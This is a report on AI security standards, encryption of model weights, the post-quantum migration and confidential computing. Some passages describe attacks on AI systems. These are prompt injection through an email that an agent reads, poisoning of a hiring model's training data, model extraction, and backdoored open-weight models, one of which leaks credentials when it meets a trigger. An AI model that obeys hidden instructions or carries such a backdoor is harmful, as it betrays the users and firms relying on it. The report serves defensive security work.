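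The testing requirements are weak. Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment process, and operators must test before deployment, but neither requirement sets a pass mark. Using independent testers is only recommended. It is also only recommended that developers evaluate whether a model's answers allow someone to reverse engineer it or its training data, which is the main concern in model extraction. A developer could have its own staff run a few routine checks, record some bad results and still meet the testing requirements, although it would also have to show how it managed the risks.

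The status of TS 104 216, ETSI's specification for evaluating systems against the standard, is unclear. The European Standard refers to it in the present tense, but techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described it as still in development, and Wired-Gov repeated this on 16 January 2026. Its contents matter because they could either turn "proportionate" into a set of questions with expected evidence or leave the judgement to each assessor. A separate ETSI specification from January 2026, TS 104 008, covers continuous auditing, which ETSI (2026) proposed because AI systems change between conventional audits.

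ETSI has announced a report, TR 104 159, that will apply the principles to generative AI. It will cover deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, with more prescriptive specifications where necessary. A technical report cannot contain requirements, so any new ones would have to go into a different type of document.

### The computing platform

A model also depends on the machines that run it. ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (TS 104 033, 2026) applies to designers of platforms that run AI in data centres and at edge sites (smaller installations close to where people use the results). ETSI (2026) announced it on 2 June as a security baseline for platforms that host training and inference. It covers the hardware, the operating software and the layer that AI applications connect to.

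ETSI does address encryption here, though mostly through recommendations. The platform shall keep models and datasets confidential while they are stored or sent. The service that does this *should* let customers encrypt with different keys, and each customer *should* manage its own. The service *should* also support hardware-bound decryption, so that only a platform with a designated AI chip can decrypt a model. A vendor could then send a model to a factory's computer without letting the factory run a copy elsewhere.

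ETSI requires confidentiality, and encryption is the expected way to achieve it. Data crossing a shared network can hardly be kept confidential any other way, and ETSI gives TLS 1.3, a widely used protocol for encrypted connections, as an example. The requirement is looser for stored weights, because a designer might rely on access controls instead. The text is easy to misread because the clause headed "Data at rest" requires only backup and recovery, and the confidentiality of stored models is covered several clauses later.

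The recommendation about keys affects who can read the weights. If the platform's owner manages every key, its administrators may be able to decrypt a customer's model, even though no other customer can. ETSI prohibits access between customers outright, but a platform whose owner holds all the keys could still conform.

ETSI requires platforms to process models and data in secure, isolated environments. Platforms must also provide a service that divides an AI chip among customers, so that one customer cannot use resources allocated to another or exceed its own quota. ETSI recommends that hardware rather than software enforce this division. It also recommends encrypting or isolating the connection between the main processor and the AI chip.

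Some of the access rules are precise enough to check in minutes:

- Designers shall disable external physical interfaces such as JTAG ports, which engineers use for debugging, after manufacture.
- Nobody shall have remote access to an account with root privilege, which gives control of the whole machine.
- The platform shall have a secure boot mechanism, which protects the integrity of the software it starts with.

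The standard requires less for detecting attacks and keeping evidence. It recommends, but does not require, a service that detects model theft and other attacks made through queries, and a check of a model's integrity before it runs. The platform must log events involving AI assets and protect the logs from unauthorised access, but protecting them from later alteration is only recommended. An intruder who gained administrator rights might therefore be able to erase the evidence on a conforming platform.

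ETSI included a table linking the platform specification to EN 304 223. The table maps the general duty to protect sensitive data to the clauses on storage, transmission and processing. It omits the provision on confidential weights, perhaps because that provision applies to developers and ETSI classifies the platform as a system operator. "Proportionate protections" therefore still has no formal link to the more detailed text that could define it. Platforms "should" support EN 304 223 but are not required to, and TS 104 033 does not require independent testing of platforms.

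### The European draft for high-risk systems

CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), known as prEN 18282, is a draft standard meant to support the cybersecurity requirements that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems. Providers that follow it would be presumed to meet those requirements once the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. It gives providers a sequence of decisions in which each step depends on the one before, whereas ETSI lists good practices by phase.

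Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains it each month on recruiters' decisions. The company would first describe the system's circumstances: its purpose, its assets and the conditions it operates in. These include a web portal through which recruiters submit their decisions. The company would then look for vulnerabilities and might find that any recruiter's account can add training records without review. One threat is that someone could use a stolen account to poison the data so that the software favours certain applicants. The company would judge the risk from the probability of such an incident and the size of the loss, select measures, test them and document each step.

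Because the steps are linked, an auditor can follow them in either direction to find threats that no measure addresses and measures that address no threat, which may be there for show. But if the company overlooks the portal at the beginning, the later documents can all be consistent with one another and still omit the attack. A mandatory annex of AI-specific assets should reduce this risk by giving every provider the same list to start from.

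For each main type of attack, the draft groups measures under five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For the poisoned hiring data, the company might:

- prevent the attack by reviewing new records before training
- detect it by looking for accounts whose decisions suddenly change
- respond by suspending the monthly retraining
- resolve it by deleting the bad records and restoring an earlier model
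- control it by limiting how much any one account can influence the result

"Control" has a narrower meaning here than in auditing: it covers only measures that limit or contain the consequences of an attack over time.

The draft applies this scheme to data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. It covers generative AI in a single subclause of about a page at most, without the five-part division. The draft defines both direct and indirect prompt injection, the attack most likely to affect the bank's agent, but the discussion seems brief compared with the roughly ten pages on the other attacks.

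CEN-CENELEC's draft covers testing at much greater length than ETSI's standard. It has separate subclauses for resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, exploitation of the model, and red-team testing, in which testers act as attackers. Other subclauses cover which events trigger a new test and what the tester should assume the attacker knows. The assumptions about the attacker's knowledge would answer part of the bank's question, since an attacker who has seen a model's code can try attacks that an outsider cannot.

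The stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, and the part on testing ends with a clause headed "Acceptance criteria". That clause shares a single page with parts of four others, so it has little room for a threshold for each attack and type of system. It more likely sets general rules under which providers choose their own thresholds, although the clauses on individual measures could contain further criteria. If providers choose the thresholds, an auditor would need to see them before testing began. Otherwise, a company that learned its software resisted 70% of poisoning attempts could then decide that 70% was enough.

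Two other features limit how much the draft can require. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible for a young field, but the result then depends on how critically someone reads the justification. The draft also excludes conventional cybersecurity, including the infrastructure an AI system runs on. So although its definition of model theft includes direct copying, most of the ordinary defences against copying, such as encrypted storage and well-managed passwords, fall under other standards.

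CEN-CENELEC submitted the draft to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date of 27 August 2025. During enquiry, national standards bodies comment and vote on the draft. In June 2026 the catalogue entry gave a publication date of 12 January 2027 and recorded no result from the enquiry. The text can change without notice until publication, so a company that conforms to the May version may have to redo some of its work.

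### NIST's profile and overlays

NIST has two projects on AI security, which differ in how much they specify. The Cyber AI Profile (*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*), released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes, such as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of stored data, but does not prescribe how to achieve them.

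For each outcome, the draft profile adds considerations for securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attackers who use AI. It also proposes priorities, which may help a company with a small security team decide where to start. But the profile is a planning tool, and each company chooses its own target and measures its own progress. It therefore has no pass-or-fail requirements, such as a requirement that developers release a hash.

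The other project, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (COSAiS), adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue. An overlay adds controls to a baseline or removes them, and can set values that the catalogue leaves open. NIST's concept paper of August 2025 proposed overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The early outline for predictive AI, from 2026, shows the plan of an overlay more than its final requirements.

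The underlying catalogue's moderate baseline, which that outline assumes, already specifically requires cryptographic protection for information in storage and in transit. However, each organisation chooses which stored information this covers, so it could comply without including its model weights. An overlay could fix this with one line that names the weights.

Its testing requirements are less reassuring. The moderate baseline requires independent assessors, who may work elsewhere in the same organisation. Only the high baseline requires penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. If the bank graded its agent as moderate, it would have to encrypt data and arrange an independent assessment, but it would not have to have the agent penetration tested unless the overlay added that control.

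### Management standards and the AI Controls Matrix

ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, requires an organisation to assess its risks, select safeguards, carry out internal audits and correct the problems they find. The 2022 edition has an annex of 93 controls, one of which requires rules for the effective use of cryptography, including key management. An organisation may leave out any of the controls if it records a justification. It lists its choices in a Statement of Applicability, and a customer can learn much more from this document than from the certificate.

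An AI developer can hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate even if its risk assessment never considered model extraction or prompt injection. ETSI EN 304 223 lists ISO/IEC 27001 among its informative references, but a company can conform to EN 304 223 without it.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same management approach to AI. It covers policy, responsibilities, data, the effects of AI systems on people, and relations with suppliers and customers. Security is only part of its subject, and none of its 38 controls is specifically about encryption. A company could use it to show that someone is responsible for an AI system and reviews its risks, but meeting the standard is much weaker evidence that an intruder would fail to steal the model.

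ISO/IEC 27090 deals directly with security threats to AI, but it is guidance, so a system could not fail an audit against it. In May 2026 it was still a draft international standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft already uses ISO/IEC 27090's definitions of data poisoning and model theft, with small changes. Shared definitions would at least let auditors in different countries describe the same attack in the same way.

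The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, published the *AI Controls Matrix* in July 2025. It lists 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The matrix extends the organisation's older one for cloud computing and adds a domain on model security. Another domain covers cryptography, encryption and key management. The older matrix calls for independent assessments at least once a year and periodic penetration testing by third parties.

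The matrix may be most useful to the bank for how it assigns responsibility. It identifies which controls belong to the cloud provider, the model provider, the company that builds the application and other parties. Many weaknesses arise because each party assumes that another is dealing with them. A bank that rents a model through an API cannot encrypt the vendor's weights, but it can ask whether the vendor has accepted the relevant controls. The matrix is voluntary, and a company can complete the accompanying questionnaire itself.

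### A line-by-line search for gaps

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues tried to measure how much documents of this kind leave out. They went line by line through three frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and data protection risk toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). They recorded 136 security concerns and scored them on risk severity, potential for attack, the gap between compliance and security, and root causes.

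They calculated that NIST's framework left 69.23% of the identified risks unaddressed and that the ICO's toolkit left 80% of the high-risk concerns unresolved. ALTAI scored highest for attack potential, at 0.51. They attributed the gaps to poorly defined processes in ALTAI and weak implementation guidance in the other two. EN 304 223 is similarly vague when it uses the words "proportionate" and "appropriate".

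The percentages are less useful than the list of concerns behind them. Whether a passage creates a security concern, and how serious it is, depends on a reader's judgement, so reporting the percentages to two decimal places overstates the method's precision. The toolkit is about data protection, ALTAI is a self-assessment checklist, and NIST's framework covers AI risks in general. Since none of the three is mainly a security standard, it is not surprising that they omit many technical safeguards, which their users may have taken from ISO/IEC 27001 or SP 800-53.

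The study also predates EN 304 223 and the 2026 texts, so its figures do not apply to them, but its method would. Independent reviewers could read the newer standards line by line and mark every requirement that a careless company could meet without becoming more secure. If they worked separately and then compared their marks, their disagreements would show which wording is too vague to audit.

### How the standards compare

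A company probably has to combine these texts. The bank could take its encryption requirements from SP 800-53, its types of test from the European draft and its division of responsibilities from the AI Controls Matrix. It would still have to decide how capable an attacker to defend against, since none of the three uses a scale like RAND's Security Levels, and in most cases it would also have to decide what counts as a pass.

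| Text | Assets covered | Precision of the requirement | Encryption | Testing required | Outside check required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Data, models, prompts, APIs, infrastructure | Mixed; often "appropriate" or "proportionate" | Not mentioned; hashes required | Yes, without a pass mark | No; independent testers recommended |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Platform, and the models and data on it | High for access and isolation, lower elsewhere | Confidentiality required; separate keys recommended | No | No |
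| CEN-CENELEC prEN 18282 (draft) | AI-specific assets; infrastructure excluded | Structured steps, with room for justified alternatives | Mostly left to other standards | Yes, by type of attack | Depends on the AI Act |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | AI systems and the organisation's wider security | Outcomes only | Protection of data, by any method | No | No |
| NIST SP 800-53, moderate baseline | Whole information system; AI overlays in preparation | High once the organisation fills in the blanks | Required in storage and transit | Control assessments; penetration testing only at the high baseline | Independent assessor, who may be internal |
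| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whatever the organisation puts in scope | Management process, with 93 selectable controls | Rules on cryptography, unless justifiably excluded | Through selectable controls | Only for certification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management of AI systems | Management process, with 38 controls | No specific control | Verification and validation, at the organisation's criteria | Only for certification |
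| ISO/IEC 27090 (draft) | AI systems | Guidance | Advice at most | No | No |
| AI Controls Matrix | Cloud-based AI, including models and data | 243 control objectives, assigned by role | Its own domain, including keys | Penetration testing in the parent matrix | Annual independent assessment in the parent matrix; self-assessment also possible |

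## What does encryption protect when models and data are stored or sent?

NIST's moderate baseline requires the bank to use two forms of encryption. Encryption at rest protects stored copies, such as a file on a disk or a backup, and encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network. Neither protects a running model, because a chip normally has to work on decrypted weights.

"Encrypted at rest" can describe very different degrees of protection. Many companies encrypt whole disks, which protects the data if someone steals the drive. But a running machine decrypts the disk for any program with permission to read it, so an intruder who has logged in sees unencrypted files. If the company also encrypts the weights file under a separate key, the intruder has to obtain that key as well. An auditor who checks only whether data is encrypted at rest would miss this difference.

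### From weights to logs

Finished weights are the easiest asset to encrypt well because they rarely change and few machines need them. Checkpoints are harder because a training run may save one every few hours, and old ones tend to stay on whatever storage was fastest at the time. A checkpoint from late in training can be nearly as valuable as the final model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, therefore calls for developers to protect weights cryptographically while generating them, as well as when storing and sending them.

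Many people and programs read, clean and relabel training data, and they often make their own copies, which stay unencrypted unless someone remembers to encrypt them. Users' prompts usually reach the operator over an encrypted connection, but that connection often ends at a machine on the edge of the operator's network. The operator has to encrypt the rest of the route separately.

The log of the bank's agent needs the same protection as the customer database, because it would contain customers' emails and account numbers and the bank might send it to an outside monitoring firm. Companies can easily overlook logs because they tend to think of them as technical records.

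### How envelope encryption works

Large systems commonly use envelope encryption, in which one key encrypts the data and another key encrypts the first. For a file of weights, it might work like this:

1. The developer's server asks a key management service for a new data key. The service returns the key in two forms, one readable and one encrypted under a master key.
2. The server encrypts the weights with the readable data key, then erases that key from its memory.
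3. The server stores the encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights. A thief who copies both still can't read either.
4. When another server needs to load the model, it sends the encrypted data key to the service and asks for decryption.
5. The service checks whether that server has permission. If so, it decrypts the data key and returns it, and the server decrypts the weights.

The master key stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that carries out cryptographic operations internally. The HSM encrypts and decrypts only the data key, which is typically 32 bytes long, so this works even for a terabyte-sized model. The developer can also change the master key without re-encrypting the model. If a thief already has the data key, though, a new master key won't help. The developer then has to re-encrypt the weights under a new data key, which still won't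 protect any copy the thief has already taken.

A developer can split authority over the master key so that no single person controls it. The HSM might require three of five officers to present smart cards before it exports a key or changes the list of permitted users. To back up the master key, developers can use a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. In its simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each officer holds one point on the line. Any two officers can draw the line and find the key, but one officer alone learns nothing about it because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height.

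### Who can use the key

Split authority is hard to apply to everyday decryption, because a server that crashed overnight would stay down until two people approved its request. Developers therefore tend to reserve split authority for exports and permission changes, and let the servers that run the model decrypt automatically.

An intruder who takes over one of those servers can get the weights without breaking the encryption or stealing the master key. The server requests the data key as usual, the service supplies it because the machine is permitted, and the intruder reads the weights from memory. An administrator who can add a machine to the permitted list can also get the weights, but more slowly.

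The protection depends on how many people and programs can trigger decryption and how well the developer secures each of them. An auditor needs the list of identities allowed to decrypt, the list of people who can change that list, and a log of decryption requests that those people can't edit. If 400 employees can start a server that loads the weights, the hardware security module (HSM) protects mainly against someone who steals a disk.

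### What a module certificate covers

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that performs encryption and handles the keys. For nearly 50 years, NIST has worked on cryptographic standards and on programmes to check that products implement them correctly, according to its *Strengthening Cryptographic Standards and Validation*. The current US standard for modules, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and NIST and its Canadian counterpart review the results before issuing a certificate.

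The standard has four levels, which are unrelated to RAND's Security Levels. Ordinary software can reach level 1. At level 2, a hardware module must show evidence of tampering, and at level 3 it must also respond to tampering, for instance by erasing its keys when someone opens the case. Level 4 requires the strongest physical protection.

This is one of the few places where AI developers can already use an international standard, independent laboratories and public certificates. But the certificate covers only a particular version of the module, in the configurations the laboratory tested. It doesn't show that the developer runs that version, has switched on its approved mode, or passes the weights through it. It also doesn't cover the permission list, so the bank could buy a level 3 HSM, let every engineer use it to decrypt, and still truthfully advertise a validated module.

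When a vendor fixes a flaw, it produces a version that the laboratory hasn't tested, and validation can take many months. Until then, the bank might have to choose between a certified module with a known weakness and a repaired one without a certificate. Criteria that require validated modules should specify what an organisation may do while it waits for validation.

### Signatures and the origin of a model

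Encryption keeps a file secret, but it doesn't always reveal whether someone has changed it. Methods known as authenticated encryption detect changes made without the key, but someone who has the key can still alter a model's weights and encrypt them again.

A published hash can't reveal tampering if an attacker can replace it along with the file. A digital signature addresses that problem. The developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who swaps the file can compute a new hash but can't produce the developer's signature. This works only if the private key stays secret and the recipient has the right public key.

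In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, they advise companies to confirm a model's origin by checking its signature before they test its behaviour. A test of how a file performs can't show which file it is. If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

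Research described in the same article supports that order. The security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in an openly published model. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and encountered the trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Ordinary tests could easily miss such a small change, but changing even one parameter would change the model's hash.

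A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key issued the file. If ProjectDiscovery had published its altered model under its own name, the signature would have been valid. A respected developer could also sign a model without knowing that someone had poisoned its training data. Signing lets a company trace a bad model to its publisher and stops a stranger from substituting another file, but someone still has to judge the publisher and test the model. Scanning matters too, because Pickle, a common format for model files, can run hidden code as soon as someone loads the file. F5 Labs, another security firm, warned that a scan by the site distributing a model doesn't guarantee safety.

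### Attacks that encryption does not stop

The bank could encrypt every file and connection and still lose money if its agent followed a malicious instruction hidden in an email. Encryption would only protect the email from tampering on the way, and the bank's server would then decrypt it for the agent as intended, with the instruction intact.

Similarly, encryption does not remove poisoned training data. If an attacker adds false records before the bank encrypts its dataset, the bank will decrypt the same false records when training starts. Encryption only stops an outsider from altering the dataset after it is encrypted.

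An encrypted connection helps an attacker attempting model extraction, because it hides the queries from everyone except the operator. The operator would therefore have to limit queries or look for suspicious patterns. An employee with permission to decrypt the weights is also using the system as intended until they copy the weights elsewhere, which encryption does not prevent.

Lists of controls sometimes overstate what encryption can do. The appendix to RAND's guide includes model poisoning among the threats that encryption at rest and in transit mitigates, but the shorter table in the main text lists only theft and stealing of the model. The shorter list is safer for an auditor to use. Both tables also list encrypting weights and restricting access to them as a defense against model extraction. These measures help against someone who copies the file, but not against someone who queries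 the interface.

### Which algorithms need replacing?

Systems generally encrypt large files with a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual choice is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Public-key methods use a pair of keys, one public and one private. They let computers that have never shared a secret agree on a key, and they also produce digital signatures. The most common public-key methods are RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

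A powerful enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve methods. No such computer exists yet, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Stolen weights may have little value by then, because newer models will have surpassed them, but exposing medical records from the training data could still harm people decades from now.

Quantum computers threaten symmetric encryption much less than public-key encryption such as RSA. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST believes its approved symmetric methods with at least 128 bits of security meet at least the lowest of its post-quantum categories. A developer that encrypts its weights with AES and protects the data key with a symmetric master key may therefore have little to change in storage. If it protected the data key with RSA instead, a thief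 could keep the encrypted weights and the encrypted key and wait for a quantum computer that can break RSA.

NIST published three replacement standards in August 2024. ML-KEM establishes shared keys, and ML-DSA produces signatures. Both are based on problems about structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The third, SLH-DSA, also produces signatures but uses hash functions. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* described it as a second line of defence based on different mathematics.

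Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) set out the US dates, and ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* gave those of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reported the earliest deadline, for purchases of US national security systems:

| Date | Who | What has to happen |
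|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | US national security systems | New purchases use quantum-resistant algorithms |
| 2028 | UK organisations | Find where they use cryptography and plan the migration |
| End of 2030 | Most sensitive US federal systems | Quantum-resistant key establishment |
| 2031 | UK organisations | Migrate the highest-priority systems |
| End of 2031 | Most sensitive US federal systems | Quantum-resistant signatures |
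| 2035 | Both countries | Complete the migration |

NIST also plans to deprecate the older public-key methods after 2030, meaning data owners may keep using them if they accept the risk, and to disallow them after 2035. The UK dates are recommendations. The US dates bind federal agencies rather than private AI developers, though they will also affect developers that sell to those agencies.

Past cryptographic transitions have taken 10 to 20 years, and progress on the move to post-quantum encryption is uneven so far. About 70% of UK internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, but the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said that the internal networks of some very large organisations still need work. An AI developer could likewise have modern encryption between its customers and its website but much older methods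 between its data centres.

### The lattice results of November 2026

AI models have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, but HAWK left NIST's selection process.

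On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, containing results from an unreleased Claude model and machine-checked proofs. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than the exponential rate cryptographers had expected.

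That statement is about very large problems and can be misleading about the sizes people use. Suppose, with invented formulas, that an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps on a problem of size n and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³). At n = 512, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one 2^729, so the new attack is far slower and does not yet make that size less secure. At n = 16,384, the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one 2^2744, so the new attack is far faster.

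The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, reached a similar conclusion about the real algorithm. It found that at the sizes used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the new attack needs far more computation than the best known attacks. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the panel, told ITPro that even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that a machine capable of the attack would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

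The panel still took the result seriously. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon but doesn't know whether the improvements could ever threaten the standards themselves. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, Anthropic said the work had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers had raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Schneier (2024) discussed an earlier alarm about lattices in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*. That alarm ended when reviewers found an error in the proof. A similar error is very unlikely this time because the proofs were machine-checked.

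The panel advised continuing the move to the new standards, because the new attack requires a far larger quantum computer than breaking RSA would. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, and using hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break all of them. On 3 December, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in the standards. It also promised to retire the older methods faster but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

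### The weaknesses nobody has published

A separate set of findings is more pressing for systems in use today. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use, and it called the threat significant. The same day, the NSA and two other US agencies said that recent advances in AI did not present an "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. In ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*, Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam said that the two statements concerned different questions. Most well-built encryption is safe today, but information that someone records now may not stay secret for as long as its owner needs.

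Whitehouse confirmed on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's lattice papers. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.

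Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had independently found encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. This suggests that the weaknesses are in the older public-key methods those standards replace, but neither company named one. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that the companies have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They now plan to migrate their own systems by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned, starting with critical systems.

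The companies' haste is probably the most useful evidence outsiders have. The companies know what the weaknesses are, and they have decided that a migration planned for several years from now should take months. Their haste doesn't prove that RSA or any other particular method is close to failing. They also have unusually valuable secrets and many capable engineers, so a small bank may not be able to match their schedule.

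Keeping a weakness in encryption secret has a clear purpose, because publishing it would help attackers before defenders had replaced the weak encryption. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) repeated a New York Times report that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research. The companies argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

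### Writing criteria that can survive a broken algorithm

An international standard that required RSA or ML-KEM could become outdated before its next edition. It could instead refer to a list of approved algorithms that a named authority keeps up to date. The December findings show that this authority would need the power to withdraw an algorithm without explaining why. Countries would also have to trust the authority, and in the December case, those outside the US and British classified channels had only the public statements to rely on.

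An organisation can't respond to the withdrawal of an algorithm unless it knows where it uses that algorithm. In MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*, the NSA's list of actions includes an inventory of public-key algorithms, digital signatures and the mechanisms that check firmware, the built-in software of a device. An AI developer could start its inventory with an entry for each copy of the weights, each dataset and each connection. Each entry would give the algorithm, the product that implements it, who can change it and the date until which the information must stay secret. The auditor could then pick a server at random and check whether its settings match the entry.

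Cryptographic agility is the ability to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it. Developers can easily claim to have it, so criteria should require them to demonstrate it. For example, criteria could require a developer to replace any algorithm that protects its weights within 90 days of the algorithm's withdrawal, and to have rehearsed a replacement in the past year. In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, Yaroslav Rosomakho of the security company Zscaler similarly proposed measuring readiness by how quickly an organisation can respond when recommendations change.

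No such deadline would work for every device. Some chips check their firmware with a signature method that the manufacturer has fixed permanently, so the developer could change it only by replacing the hardware. For those chips, the requirement has to apply at the time of purchase. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA advises organisations to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. Criteria could accept this as a temporary measure with an end date.

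Hybrids reduce the urgency because they combine two methods, commonly ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method, and stay secure as long as either one does. But if the unpublished weaknesses turn out to affect elliptic curves, such a hybrid would depend on ML-KEM's structured lattice alone, a kind of mathematics Anthropic now trusts less. The panel has asked NIST to standardise a more diverse set of public-key methods, even if they are somewhat less efficient. Until it does, an auditor should record which mathematical problems a hybrid depends on, not just that it contains two algorithms.

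## Can a model be protected while it is running?

Even if a developer encrypts every stored copy of the weights, the server that runs the model holds them in readable form in memory. Anyone who controls that server can copy them and read users' prompts and the model's answers. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by running the model in a hardware-isolated area that the server's operator should not be able to read. Homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation keep the data hidden even from the computers that process it, but they are still much too slow for most uses of language models.

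### From isolated memory to a released key

Engineers call the isolated area a trusted execution environment (TEE). In a data centre it is usually a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others. Intel's technology for this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Loading a model works roughly like this:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host's operating system and its hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, never receive.
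2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, called the measurement.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), signs a report on its own firmware and settings. These signed reports are the attestation.
4. A key service compares the reports with a list of approved states. It releases the key to the weights only if they match.
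5. Software inside the isolated area decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over an encrypted link. If the model needs several GPUs, they encrypt the traffic between them as well.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, found that the protection on NVIDIA's H100 GPU depends on a trusted processor, such as one with TDX or SEV-SNP. A flaw in that processor can therefore expose the model's weights even if the GPU works as designed.

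### Who is protected from whom?

The same hardware can protect different people, depending on who controls the key and who checks the measurement. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties with reasons to distrust one another: the model's owner, the company that runs the machines and the customer who supplies the data.

Some services use confidential computing to protect the customer's data. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere announced it for Model Vault, which runs a model for a single customer. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the aim is to hide prompts from both Cohere and the cloud provider. But if Cohere's software inside the isolated area logged the prompts, attestation would confirm only that this software was running unaltered. Cohere plans to publish the software so that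 independent auditors can check that it doesn't log or export data.

Other designs protect the developer. Suppose a vendor lets the bank run a proprietary model in the bank's own data centre, but doesn't want the bank's administrators, who control the machines, to copy the weights. Isolating the software hides the weights from them, but it also makes it harder for the bank to see what the software is doing. The bank would therefore have to use controls outside the isolated environment to restrict the software's network connections.

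NVIDIA excludes application vulnerabilities and attacks on availability from what its design covers. Prompt injection and model extraction also remain possible.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) in September 2026 as an open specification for protecting a model on somebody else's machines. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quoted OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, as saying that "WCM protects the model from the customer." ETSI's platform specification, TS 104 033, similarly recommends decryption only on designated hardware, but WCM describes the exchange in detail.

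The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the conditions for unlocking them, including the approved measurements and the required hardware evidence. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key service, both sign it. When the bank starts its server, the server requests a challenge from the key service, a value that the service will accept only once. The server returns attestation that covers the challenge, its software's measurement and a public key created for this launch. The service checks the signatures, the certificates and whether anyone has revoked them. It then encrypts the model's key so that only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt it.

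The challenge stops the bank from reusing last week's report after changing the software. The new public key is meant to prevent a relay attack, in which a compromised machine forwards a genuine machine's evidence to obtain the model's key.

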